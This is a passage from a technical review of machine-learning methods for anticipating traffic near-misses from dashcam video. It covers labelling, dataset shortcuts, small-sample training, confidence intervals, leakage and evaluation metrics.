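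Human reactions provide a more practical reference. The ten annotators described earlier had a median alert time, the point at which they would have acted, of 1.70 seconds before impact. The mean was 1.81 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.82, and 90% of the times were between 0.70 and 3.47 seconds. Goldshmidt and colleagues suspect that alerts more than 3.47 seconds before impact were mostly responses to normal variations in traffic.

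Even with ten annotators, the label depends on how a team combines the annotators' answers. Suppose they mark the same event at 3.1, 2.6, 2.2, 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.5, 1.3, 1.1 and 0.6 seconds before impact. Goldshmidt and colleagues use the median, which is 1.7 seconds. Moura and colleagues use the second-latest mark, 1.1 seconds, because they wanted shorter intervals before impact and closer agreement. The average interval in the public Nexar set is 1.6 seconds and the longest is 4.5. The interval in many of its videos is only a few frames, which is too short for a human driver to react.

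A simpler method is to label a fixed period before every event as positive. Goldshmidt and colleagues tested three lengths for this *label window*:

| Label window | Precision | Recall | AP | AUC | Mean warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0.792 | 0.896 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 3.1 s |
| 1.5 s | 0.785 | 0.939 | 0.931 | 0.935 | 3.9 s |
| 2.0 s | 0.741 | 0.964 | 0.925 | 0.931 | 4.6 s |

Lengthening the window from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds raised recall by about 7 percentage points but lowered precision by 5. The model also raised its alarms a second and a half earlier. The researchers preferred a 1.5-second window as the best balance, but the differences in AP are small and another training run might reverse them. All three versions warned well before the human median of 1.7 seconds, and some of those early alarms may have been responses to harmless traffic.

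The median alert time was 1.70 seconds, so in more than half of the events a two-second window starts before the annotators saw any reason to act. Lengthening the window from one second to two doubles the number of positive examples but adds no new events, and the added examples are the ones most likely to have the wrong label. With one example per frame at eight frames per second, 150 events give 1,200 positives with a one-second window and 2,400 with a two-second window.

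*Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026) sets its horizon at two seconds, based on statistics from the training data. Bao and colleagues avoid a sharp cut-off by treating every frame before a crash as positive but giving earlier frames less weight. They multiply the penalty for a frame *s* seconds before the crash by e^(−s), which is 0.37 at one second and 0.05 at three. The penalty for a missed warning just before impact is therefore about 20 times the penalty for one three seconds earlier.

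### What ten wrong labels cost

If ten clips of ordinary driving are mislabelled as near-misses, they make up 6.7% of a set of 150 positives but only 0.07% of 15,000. They can affect training much more than these shares suggest, because with cross-entropy loss each clip pushes the model's output in proportion to the gap between its label and its score.

If the model gives the ten mislabelled clips a score of 0.05 and every genuine near-miss 0.90, their gaps from the positive label of 1 are 0.95 and 0.10.

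| | 150 positives | 15,000 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Push from the ten wrong labels | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 |
| Push from the correct labels | 140 × 0.10 = 14 | 14,990 × 0.10 = 1,499 |
| Share from the wrong labels | 40% | 0.6% |

In the small set, the ten wrong labels account for 40% of the positives' total influence on training. The network can end up giving similar ordinary driving higher scores, which causes false alarms, or memorising the ten clips. Wrong labels in a test set distort the measured performance. If ten of 150 test positives show ordinary driving, a model that judges every clip correctly will have a measured recall of only 140/150, or 93%.

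Large sets usually contain more wrong labels than small ones. If 10 of 150 positives are mislabelled, the same error rate would give 1,000 wrong labels among 15,000. One person can check all of a small set, since watching 150 clips of 40 seconds takes 100 minutes. Watching 15,000 takes 167 hours.

On a larger set, a model can help find the clips that most need checking. Orlova and colleagues trained a small model on DoTA, ranked the clips by how often it disagreed with their labels, and reviewed the highest-ranked by hand. They found events with badly wrong times and files that joined two unrelated clips, and corrected about 1% of the dataset. They also briefly checked DADA-2000 the same way and found no significant problems. They kept the original DoTA labels when comparing their models with earlier results, because correcting the test labels would have made the comparison unfair.

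Using a model's predictions to find wrong labels is less reliable with only a few hundred clips, because a network that has memorised a wrong label will predict it. A developer can reduce the problem by dividing the recordings into five groups, training on four, checking the labels in the fifth, and repeating this for each group. The method also tends to flag unusual but correctly labelled events, so a person should make the final decision on each clip.

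Having several people label each clip prevents some errors. The labels in *VZCrash* are a consensus of three reviewers. For Nexar, at least two annotators had to agree on attributes such as the weather and whether the event was visible. For event times, the median is safer than the mean when there are few annotators. If three people mark an event at 1.5, 1.7 and 4.0 seconds before impact, the median is 1.7 seconds, but the mean is 2.4, which is far from all three marks.

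### Choosing the negatives

A model learns whatever best separates the positives from the negatives, which may have nothing to do with danger. In CCD, the best-known example, the 1,500 crashes came from YouTube and the 3,000 clips of normal driving from BDD100K, a large public collection of driving video. *VAGNet* describes the crash videos as mostly low quality and the normal ones as high quality. A network could therefore separate the two groups by signs of heavy compression without learning what leads to a crash.

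The published results fit this explanation. Bao and colleagues compared their model with an older one by Chan and colleagues, taking the older model's DAD figures from earlier papers and testing it on CCD themselves. The older model's AP was 48.1% on DAD and 99.6% on CCD, although a random ranking would score about a third on either dataset. Bao and colleagues' model scored 53.7% and 99.5%. On CCD, its average warning time was 4.74 seconds in five-second clips, so its score typically passed the alarm threshold almost as soon as the video started, when there is often no sign of the coming crash.

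The evidence is indirect, since the crashes in CCD may also be easier to anticipate than those in DAD. A developer can test for a shortcut by training a model on only the first frame of each clip. If the model still separates the classes almost perfectly, the clips probably differ in something other than danger. *VAGNet* and *STAGNet*, which come from the same research group, leave CCD out of their experiments.

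The usual remedy is to take positives and negatives from the same source. DoTA and DADA-2000 contain only accident videos, so *VAGNet* takes five-second negatives from the normal driving before each crash, which keeps the camera and compression the same in both classes. This produced 745 negatives from DoTA and 1,361 from DADA-2000. *VAGNet* keeps clips from the same video in the same split.

Negatives should also end well before the danger begins, or some will show the start of a crash. Goldshmidt and colleagues use the first four seconds of a video as a negative only if the human alert came at least 4.5 seconds after the video started. Few videos were long enough, so they obtained only 40 negatives from DoTA and 38 from DADA-2000. With 40 negatives, one false alarm changes the false-positive rate by 2.5 percentage points. *Agent Centric Risk Assessment* (2017), which covers many kinds of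 accident, also leaves a gap between its negative and positive segments.

Taking negatives from crash videos introduces a new bias. The negatives come from early in the video and the positives from late in it, so a model can learn to separate them by anything that changes over the recording, such as a title at the start or a replay at the end of an online video. The quiet driving before a crash also contains few of the situations that cause false alarms, such as a car merging closely but safely. A model trained on these clips may learn that any nearby vehicle means danger and perform badly in heavy traffic.

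Nexar avoids part of this problem because its negatives come from separate recordings made by its own cameras. Hard braking or sudden acceleration triggered these recordings too, so a jolt alone doesn't identify a positive. A model could still use the position of the event to tell positives from negatives, because most events occur near the middle of the video. Moura and colleagues therefore gave each negative test video an invented event time near its midpoint and cut it as if something had happened there. Zhou also uses invented event times for the negatives.

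Even when both classes come from the same cameras, a developer should compare their resolution, location, time of day and weather. If 60% of the near-misses happened at night but only 20% of the negatives did, a model can use darkness to help tell them apart. Choosing negatives that match the near-misses on these features removes such clues, but the negatives then no longer represent normal driving. Negatives selected by a braking trigger don't represent it either. To estimate how often an alarm would sound in daily use, the developer needs a separate sample of continuous, unselected driving from the same vehicles.

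## Training from scratch on a few hundred clips

The simplest baseline is a network trained from scratch. Its weights start at random values, so everything it learns about roads, vehicles and movement must come from the labelled clips.

### What theory can guarantee

Learning theory limits how far the error on new events can exceed the training error. If a single network is chosen before anyone looks at the clips and is then tested on n independent clips, its error on them may by chance be lower than its true error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it is lower by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).

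Training makes such luck more likely, because it searches a whole set of possible networks, H, for one that does well on these particular clips. If H contains |H| networks, the chance that at least one of them has a shortfall greater than ε is at most |H| × e^(−2nε²). Setting that chance to a small value δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

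test error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Here "test error" means the true error rate on new events of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues trained a SlowFast network on 172 clips. The PyTorch library lists 62.83 million weights for the standard network of that size. At 32 bits per weight, the number of possible networks is 2 to the power of about 2 billion, so ln|H| is about 1.39 billion. With δ at 0.05, ln(1/δ) is only about 3, and the gap is √(1.39 billion / 344), or about 2,010.

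An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this guarantees nothing. Allowing each weight only two possible values would still leave a gap of 356. Reducing the gap to 0.1 at 32 bits per weight would take about 70 billion clips. With 172 clips, the bound is informative only if the choice of networks is tiny:

| Networks to choose from | Largest gap with 172 clips |
|---|---|
| 1 (chosen in advance) | 0.09 |
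| 1,000 | 0.17 |
| 2^120 | 0.50 |
| 2^(2 billion) | 2,010 |

Even a gap of 0.5 is useless when half the examples are positive, because guessing already has an error rate of 0.5.

### Why a large network may work anyway

The bound covers the worst case, so a network can still generalise when the bound guarantees nothing. In a well-known demonstration, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the true labels of a set of images with random ones and trained several standard networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels easily, and their test error was no better than chance. The same networks generalise when the labels are real, so the number of weights alone can't determine whether a network generalises.

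Researchers disagree about how well they understand this. The title of *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still called it a mystery, whereas Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that older theory explains it. A large network can represent almost any solution, but its design and training favour simple ones. Wilson illustrates this with a 15th-order polynomial fitted with a larger penalty on its higher-order terms. It fits a straight line to data that fall on one, and uses the higher-order terms only when simpler ones don't fit. On three test problems, it did at least as well as ordinary 2nd-order and 15th-order polynomials, whatever the amount of data.

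The same idea gives a more flexible bound if we assign each possible network h a weight P(h) before training, with the weights adding up to 1, and replace ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). Equal weights of 1/|H| give the finite-class bound again. If networks with short descriptions get larger weights, a trained network that compresses into a small file has a tighter bound, however many parameters it has. According to Wilson, bounds of this type give meaningful guarantees even for some language models with billions of parameters.

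Generalisation bounds based on description length are too weak to be useful for a training set of 172 clips. To guarantee a gap under 0.5 between training and test error, the description of the trained network could be at most about 120 bits long, the size of 15 characters of plain text. The description can leave out anything fixed before training, so for a pretrained model it needs to cover only what fine-tuning changed, but 120 bits is very little even for that. Whether a particular network generalises from a few hundred clips therefore has to be tested by experiment.

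Some researchers use simpler models to avoid the risk of overfitting. *Smartphone-Based Detection of Potentially Critical Cycling Manoeuvres for Proactive Cycling Safety Assessment* used random forests and other conventional methods instead of neural networks, because its labelled set was small and a high-capacity model might have overfitted. Simpler models are easier to use with motion-sensor readings than with video, where researchers first have to turn millions of pixel values into a few useful measurements.

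### How a small training set misleads a network

A network can easily memorise a dataset this small. The standard SlowFast network has about 365,000 weights for each of the 172 clips. Once it has memorised a clip by some irrelevant detail and gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the clip has almost no further influence on the weights, so more training is unlikely to replace that detail with a better clue.

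Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, measured how much capacity a network needs to memorise its training data. They randomised the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained networks of different widths on it. Memorising larger training sets required wider networks, so small sets are easier to memorise. They also cite earlier evidence that networks often learn simple patterns before they fit noise, which is the reasoning behind early stopping. However, Zhang and colleagues had 57 validation clips, which give only a rough idea of when to stop.

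CCD has a *shortcut* because its crashes and ordinary driving came from different sources, but a small dataset can also have shortcuts by chance, even if its developer collected both classes in the same way. Suppose half of 172 clips are near-misses, and a network can detect 10,000 features that have nothing to do with danger, each present in a random half of the clips. About 40 of those features will match the labels on at least 60% of the clips by luck. With 17,200 clips, almost certainly none will. A network trained on the smaller set can combine many of these features into a confident score that doesn't predict danger in new events.

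*Windows from one clip* are poor substitutes for new clips, because they show the same road, weather and vehicles. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much they add. If each of n clips supplies m windows, and the correlation between windows from the same clip is ρ, they are worth this many independent windows:

effective number = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 172 clips, ten windows per clip and a within-clip correlation of 0.8, the 1,720 windows are equivalent to about 210 independent ones. Taking 100 windows from each clip raises that to only 214, and the limit is 172/0.8 = 215 however many windows are taken. The formula describes the precision of an average, such as an error rate, so it is only a guide for training. A network can still learn from extra windows that an event may occur at different moments or positions in the frame.

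The same caution applies to per-frame results. *Leveraging Deep Learning and Multimodal Large Language Models for Near-Miss Detection* reports 90% accuracy per frame at separating crashes, near-misses and normal driving. At 30 frames per second, a ten-second clip has 300 frames but shows only one event. To judge such a result, a reader needs to know how many separate events were in the test set and whether frames from any of those events were also used for training.

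Results also vary with the *random seed*, the number that determines a network's starting weights and usually the order of its training examples. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same images from different starting weights. With real labels, the networks made similar predictions on both training and unseen images. With random labels, they ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they became more confident while disagreeing more with each other. A video model trained on a few hundred clips probably falls between these extremes, since it learns some real signs of danger and memorises the rest.

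A small test set may not reveal these differences. Two models that give the same answers on all 58 test clips could still differ on up to 5% of similar clips (0.95^58 ≈ 0.05). They could differ on a much larger share of snowy-road clips, for example, if the test set has none. Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence that two models agree, because models that are each right on 72 of 108 segments could make their 36 errors on entirely different segments and so disagree on 72.

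A developer can check for this with little effort by training five models with different seeds and comparing their predictions on unlabelled footage. Attri and Guth cite earlier research in which disagreement between separately trained networks closely tracked their error on new data. Frequent disagreement is therefore a warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence that the models are accurate, because all five may have learned the same shortcut.

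### A SlowFast network trained on 172 clips

Zhang and colleagues trained a network from scratch using 287 clips from the Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology archive, as a quick initial analysis. The clips cover five common types of accident in Japan: crossing collisions, right turns, left turns, pedestrian crossings and rear-end collisions. If the types were equally common in the training and test sets, there were about 34 training clips and 12 test clips of each type.

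SlowFast has two streams of layers. The Slow stream takes two frames and does about 80% of the computation in the researchers' example, while the Fast stream takes eight frames and does the rest. The Fast stream can process more frames with less computation because it computes far fewer features from each. Connections between the streams add the Fast stream's information about motion to the Slow stream's more detailed features, and the last layer uses both streams' features to produce a score.

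Zhang and colleagues chose SlowFast partly because its two streams resemble two types of cell in the human visual system, one sensitive to rapid movement and the other to colour and detail. This resemblance is not evidence that the network can learn from few examples. They used a deep version with a ResNet-101 backbone and added a module that relates distant parts of the frame to each other.

Making SlowFast deeper improves its accuracy only slightly, even when data are plentiful. PyTorch lists 34.57 million weights for the ResNet-50 version and 62.83 million for the ResNet-101 version, with accuracies of 76.9% and 77.9% on Kinetics, a large collection of clips of human actions. PyTorchVideo's *Model Zoo and Benchmarks* lists no pretraining for these models, so SlowFast can learn well from scratch when it has hundreds of thousands of clips.

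Each near-miss clip lasts 15 seconds, with the event at the tenth second. Zhang and colleagues labelled the first five seconds "safe driving" and the next five "near-miss", and left out the rest. They kept both segments from a clip in the same set, and the 172 training clips gave 344 segments. To limit overfitting, they varied the image size, used dropout, which switches off a random half of the features in part of the network at each training step, and used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Such measures can help, but *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* found that they are neither necessary nor, on their own, sufficient for good generalisation.

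The network trained for 196 epochs, which may be reasonable because small datasets can need more passes. Attri and Guth found that, with real labels, their networks needed roughly 10 + 75,000/n epochs to reach 95% training accuracy on n images, which gives about 12 epochs for 50,000 images and 34 for 3,125. Zhang and colleagues plot a falling training error but don't state its final value, so the gap between training and test error is unknown.

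On the test set, the network gave these results:

| | Predicted near-miss | Predicted safe |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss segments | 30 | 24 |
| Safe segments | 12 | 42 |

The network classified 72 of 108 test segments correctly (66.67%), compared with 50% for guessing. It caught 30 of 54 near-misses and raised 12 false alarms. However, the 58 test clips should have produced 116 segments, and the paper doesn't explain the missing eight. They may be both segments from four clips. With them included, the accuracy would be between 62% and 69%.

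### The margin of error

Another 58 clips from the same archive would have given a somewhat different accuracy. A *confidence interval* shows how large that chance variation could be. For a proportion p measured on n independent examples, the 95% score interval, which works better on small samples than the usual ± formula, runs from centre − h to centre + h, where z = 1.96 and

centre = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)

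h = z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the accuracy, p is 0.667 and n is 108. The 95% confidence interval has a centre of 0.661 and a half-width, h, of 0.088, so it runs from 57% to 75%. Over many repetitions of the study, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true accuracy.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72/108 = 67% | 57–75% |
| Recall | 30/54 = 56% | 42–68% |
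| Precision | 30/42 = 71% | 56–83% |
| False-positive rate | 12/54 = 22% | 13–35% |

The network probably does better than guessing, but the test can't show whether it catches fewer than half of near-misses or two-thirds of them. The intervals also don't account for any drop in performance on other roads or for variation between seeds, since the researchers report a single result.

Even the lower end of the false-positive range would be too high for a driver-warning system. An hour of driving contains 720 five-second segments, so a 22% rate would mean about 160 false alarms an hour, with a range of roughly 95 to 250. The rate might be different in continuous ordinary driving, because every safe segment in the test comes from just before a near-miss.

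### Two segments from the same scene

The accuracy interval assumes 108 independent segments, but they came in pairs from the same clips, so the correct interval could be wider or narrower. If the network gets both segments of a clip right or both wrong, the second adds little information and the interval should be wider. If it gives both segments the same answer, it gets exactly one right because their labels differ, so accuracy varies less from clip to clip and the interval should be narrower.

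The network detected the near-miss in 30 clips and raised a false alarm on 12, so at least 18 of the 30 had no false alarm. If the 108 segments are 54 complete pairs, it got both segments right on between 18 and 30 clips, and both wrong on 18 fewer, or between 0 and 12. The margin on the accuracy is about ±6 percentage points if it got both wrong on no clips and about ±11 if it did so on 12, compared with ±9 for independent segments. The margin on recall is unaffected, because recall uses only one segment from each clip.

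The result is also unlikely to be luck. In the least favourable case, the network got both segments right on 30 clips and both wrong on 12. Guessing would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

This pairing is the best feature of the study's design. Both segments show the same street, camera, weather and time of day, so a network that recognised only the scene would give both the same answer and score exactly 50%. The accuracy above 50% must come from something that changes between the first five seconds and the next five.

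The network may have learned to recognise a car that is slowing sharply rather than danger, because emergency braking is one of the archive's triggers and the near-miss segment ends at the event. It may also be relying on location. Most of the five accident types happen at junctions or crossings, so the first segment will often show the approach and the second the junction itself. A network that only recognised arriving at a junction could do well on this test and then raise an alarm at every junction in normal driving. Testing the network on clips of ordinary driving through the same junctions, including some with hard braking for a red light, would help check both explanations.

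Zhang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's score. In one near-miss example, the Slow stream responded most strongly to an area around a T-junction where a car appeared a few seconds later. The network may have detected the hazard or only the junction, and a few selected images aren't enough to tell which.

The labels may also explain some of the 24 misses. The near-miss segment starts five seconds before the event, but the annotators in Goldshmidt and colleagues' study typically saw a reason to act only 1.7 seconds before impact, so much of the segment may look like ordinary driving. If the network's eight frames are spread evenly over the five seconds, only two or three fall within the last 1.7. *Near-Miss Incident Classification from Dashcam Video Using SlowFast Networks* (Zhang, Kato and colleagues, 2024) reports that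 signs of a near-miss are more obvious and easier to learn in a later part of the clip, but using a later window also leaves a driver less time to respond.

### The comparison with 4,200 samples

Zhang and colleagues say their network did better with 287 samples than an older method did with 4,200. The older method is from Yamamoto, Kurashima and Toda (2022), *Classifying Near-Miss Traffic Incidents through Video, Sensor, and Object Features*. If the results were comparable, this would be strong evidence that a better network could make up for a small dataset.

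The tasks appear to differ. Zhang and colleagues separated two parts of the same near-miss clip. Yamamoto and colleagues wanted to find near-misses among recordings of mostly regular driving and tag them by the object involved, such as a pedestrian or bicycle. Their video-only version had a recall of 43%. That would be worse than guessing between two equally common classes, which suggests that their network had to choose among more than two.

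The papers also seem to calculate their scores differently. In three of the four rows of older results, recall is identical to accuracy. This always happens when recall is averaged over all the classes in proportion to their size, because the result is the share of correct answers. Zhang and colleagues' recall covers only near-misses. The last row of this table averages Zhang and colleagues' scores over both classes. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

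| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamamoto and colleagues, video only | 44.6% | 43.1% | 43.4% | Not given |
| Yamamoto and colleagues, video, sensors and objects | 65.8% | 65.8% | 65.7% | 65.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, near-miss class | 71.4% | 55.6% | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, average of both classes | 67.5% | 66.7% | 66.3% | 66.7% |

The claimed improvement of 19 percentage points in F1 comes from comparing the first and third rows. The older method with sensor and object data had higher recall and F1 than the new network had on near-misses. Averaged over both classes, the new network's scores are slightly higher, but the differences are far smaller than the margin of error.

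Even similar percentages wouldn't show that the methods are equally good, because the tasks probably have different numbers of classes. The test clips also differ, because Zhang and colleagues copied the older figures from the 2022 paper instead of running that method on their own 58 clips. A fair comparison would train both methods on the same 172 clips and test them on the same events with the same labels. Without that comparison, the study doesn't show that SlowFast needs less data.

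The first limitation Zhang and colleagues list is the size of their dataset. They call 287 samples "a very small dataset for deep learning models" and say more clips may improve the results.

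## Testing a model when the test set holds few events

Zhang and colleagues tested on 54 near-miss segments, which left their network's recall anywhere between 42% and 68%. Only more events can narrow that range much, but careless testing can also make the result wrong. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Group clips that share a source video, driver or place, and keep each group in one set.
2. Put some groups aside and don't test on them until the end.
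3. Train and test on the rest in several folds, with several random seeds.
4. Choose the alarm threshold on validation data and leave it alone during testing.
5. Report every result with an interval.

### Splitting by video, driver and place

A test score is too high if the model has already trained on some of the test material, a problem known as leakage. According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), this commonly happens when almost identical frames from one sequence end up in both the training and test sets, or when both sets contain footage from the same part of a city.

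Duplicates shared between the training and test sets can greatly inflate a model's test score. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) examined a model that draws outlines on geospatial images. Its average precision (AP) was 79.7% on test images that were also in the training set and 65.4% on the others. Its AP on the whole test set was 79.4%, which suggests that most of the test images were duplicates.

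Dashcam datasets carry the same risk. Many of DAD's clips come from the same video, so a random split of the clips would put parts of one video in both the training and test sets. Datasets also share videos. The MM-AU collection, used in *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), includes videos from CCD, DoTA and DADA-2000, so a developer who trains on MM-AU and tests on DoTA may be testing on training clips. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how to search for such copies with a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image.

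It is harder to notice when training and test scenes come from the same places. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) studied models that plan an automated car's path. In NAVSIMv1, the standard benchmark for these models, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. The researchers made a second split that put each district entirely in either the training set or the test set. They trained each model on both splits and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The versions trained on the new split scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower on a 100-point scale. A baseline without cameras or other sensors lost only 1.5 points.

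The model whose score fell the most did 6.9 points worse at places where the original training drives had passed in the same direction, and 0.7 points worse elsewhere. Most of its advantage under the original split therefore came from having trained on those streets. Testing each version on its own test set hides much of this, because the two sets differ in difficulty. In that comparison, the same model lost only 2.1 points and the baseline gained 2.3.

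The effect on near-miss models may be larger or smaller, but a fleet passes the same junctions every day, so a network could learn that near-misses happen at one of them. It could also learn to associate near-misses with particular drivers, since each driver has their own car, camera position and set of routes.

Grouping clips by video, driver and place at once can be difficult because the links form chains. If clip A shares a driver with clip B, and clip B shares a junction with clip C, all three belong in the same group. In a small fleet, such chains may join nearly every clip, and the developer then has to drop some clips or decide which link matters most. Splitting by place also changes the mix of scenes. In Poh and colleagues' new split, Las Vegas's share of the test scenes rose from 33.5% to 55.6%.

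### Folds, seeds and the untouched set

*Cross-validation* makes better use of a small number of events by testing on all of them. The developer divides the groups into five folds and tests on each in turn, using a model trained on the other four. Suppose there are 150 near-misses and the model catches 80% of them. With a single test set of 30 events, it would catch 24, and the 95% confidence interval for recall would be 63–90%. With five folds, the total would be 120 of 150, and the interval would be 73–86%. The second interval is slightly too narrow, because it combines results from five models that share much of their training data. It also describes the training method rather than the final model, since the developer will install none of the five.

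*VAGNet* and Vipulananthan and colleagues use five folds for DoTA and DADA-2000. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) also use five folds in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, to test a monitor that estimates whether an automated car's planned path will lead to a collision. They train on three folds, validate on one and test on one. Their 2,439 simulated runs come from only 14 street scenes, so they keep all runs of a scene in the same fold.

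AP is difficult to use with cross-validation. If 13 positives are split across five folds, each fold has two or three, and the AP of a single fold means very little. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by pooling the scores from all folds before calculating AP, but pooling assumes that a score of 0.7 means the same thing in all five models.

*Random seeds* can matter as much as the method. Xiong and colleagues' better monitor averages four networks trained with different starting weights and negatives. When each network was tested separately on the same real driving with the same planner, AP ranged from 47.6% to 57.4%. A developer who trained one network and another who trained four and reported the best could publish results almost ten points apart for the same design. The average and range over all seeds are more informative than a single result.

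The highest score among several models tends to overstate that model's accuracy, even if all the models are equally good. Suppose 20 models each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors on 100 test clips. The standard error of each score is 4 percentage points. The highest of 20 normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring model would average about 87.5% on the test clips but only 80% on new ones. Real models tend to make errors on the same clips, which reduces the overstatement.

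This kind of selection is likely on a public leaderboard, because teams submit repeatedly and keep what scores well. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* cites evidence that repeated testing on a withheld set can make the score unreliable, though it doesn't necessarily lead to the wrong choice of model. Researchers have kept using the Nexar test since the competition. *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* reports a mean AP of 0.895, against 0.885 for the winner. A lead of 0.01 on clips from 568 videos could easily be due to chance.

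A held-out test set protects against this only if the developer doesn't use it to make design choices. On real driving data, Xiong and colleagues chose their monitor's design using 30% of the training scenes and ran the final evaluation once. A developer with 300 near-misses might set aside 60 for the final test, from vehicles that don't appear in the other 240, and cross-validate on the rest. If the developer changes the model because of the result on those 60, they have become validation data, and the next final test needs new events.

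### Average precision with few or many positives

After Goldshmidt and colleagues kept only the crashes involving the ego-vehicle, DAD's test set had 13 positives and 301 negatives. A model that ranks all 13 positives first has an AP of 1.00. If it ranks one of them last instead, AP falls to (12 + 13/314) / 13 = 0.93. If it ranks one negative first and the 13 positives directly after it, AP falls to 0.83, because that negative lowers the precision at every positive. The Nexar test set has 672 positives, so either error would leave AP above 0.99.

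The paper lists 314 clips in the DAD test set where it describes the data, but 116 in the results table. Only the total of 314 is consistent with the reported scores. If 13 of 116 clips were positive, a model with an AUC of 0.6 would have an AP of at least 0.13, but the two older models have AUCs of about 0.6 and APs of 0.06. With 314 clips, the minimum AP would be 0.05.

The share of positives also determines the score expected from guessing. Each cell in the last four columns gives AP, then AUC. The rule-based system raises an alarm when a detected object comes within a set distance.

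| Test set | Positives | AP from guessing | UString | Rule-based system | Nexar model, 1,500 videos | Nexar model, 40,000 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 13 of 314 | 0.04 | 0.06, 0.61 | 0.11, 0.69 | 0.66, 0.87 | 0.94, 0.99 |
| Nexar | 672 of 1,344 | 0.50 | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.58, 0.64 | 0.86, 0.88 | 0.91, 0.91 |
| DADA-2000 | 75 of 113 | 0.66 | 0.69, 0.57 | 0.77, 0.78 | 0.87, 0.77 | 0.90, 0.87 |
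| DoTA | 327 of 367 | 0.89 | 0.90, 0.54 | 0.94, 0.69 | 0.94, 0.70 | 0.95, 0.72 |

On DoTA, even the best model's AP of 0.95 is only slightly above what guessing would achieve, and its AUC of 0.72 means it separates the classes only moderately well. The model trained on 40,000 videos has a higher AP on DoTA than on DADA-2000 but a much lower AUC.

AUC is also imprecise when a test set has few negatives. DoTA has only 40, so an AUC of 0.70 has a 95% margin of about ±0.08 by a standard approximation. AUC can also miss differences among the highest-scored videos, which are the ones that trigger alarms. On DADA-2000, the rule-based system and the model trained on 1,500 videos have nearly the same AUC, but the model's AP is ten points higher, so its highest scores are more reliable.

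Comparing APs from different papers can mislead for the same reason. UString has an AP of 0.90 on DoTA in Goldshmidt and colleagues' test and 0.75 in *VAGNet*. The 0.75 is the better result because half of *VAGNet*'s clips are positive, so guessing would score 0.50. *VAGNet* balances the classes partly to avoid inflated APs.

### Intervals for AP and for perfect scores

AP has no simple formula for its margin of error, so researchers usually estimate it with a *bootstrap*. They draw clips at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new set of the original size. Some clips appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate AP on the new set, repeat the process a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

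In the DAD example, suppose a model ranks 12 of the 13 positives first and the other last, for an AP of 0.93, and the bootstrap draws positives and negatives separately. The low-ranked positive is absent from 35% of the resampled test sets, which have an AP of 1.00. It appears once in 38%, twice in 19%, three times in 6% and more often in just over 1%. The 2.5th percentile falls among the sets with three copies, which have an AP of 0.78, and the 97.5th among those with none, so the 95% interval runs from 0.78 to 1.00.

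Clips from the same recording are not independent, so the bootstrap has to draw whole recordings. For the Nexar test, that means drawing from 568 videos instead of 1,344 clips. Xiong and colleagues draw whole scenes 2,000 times. On 150 scenes, their better monitor has an AP of 61.8% for one planner (interval 48.8–72.9%), and an alternative based on five separately trained planners has an AP of 42.7% (interval 30.5–56.2%). Each draw contains the same hard and easy scenes for both monitors, so the researchers also calculated the difference within each draw. It was 19.1 points, with an interval of 8.1 to 29.4, which excludes zero even though the monitors' separate intervals overlap.

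The bootstrap fails when a model makes no errors, because every resampled set then gives a perfect score too. The *rule of three* instead gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 3/n on the true miss rate p when a model catches all n events. If the events are independent, the chance of catching them all is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. A model that catches all 30 near-misses in a test could therefore still have a true miss rate of up to about 10%. For 13 events the exact limit is 21%, and showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 events without a miss.

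The rule also applies to false alarms over time. Xiong and colleagues had about 50 minutes of real driving for their final test and said this was too little to measure a rate of one false alarm an hour. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms in 50 minutes, its true rate could be as high as 3.6 an hour. The monitor would have to run for three hours without a false alarm to show a rate below one an hour.

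### From a balanced test to the road

Suppose a model has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. In a test with 100 positives and 100 negatives, it raises 90 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so its precision is 90/95, or about 95%. In general, if π is the share of windows that contain an event:

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

One real event per 100 hours is a plausible rate for a private car, since the 100-Car study recorded a crash or near-miss about every 51 hours. An hour of driving has 1,800 two-second windows, so if each event fills one window, π is 1 in 180,000 at this rate. In 100 hours, the model detects 0.9 events on average and raises about 9,000 false alarms, or 90 an hour, so its precision is about 0.01%.

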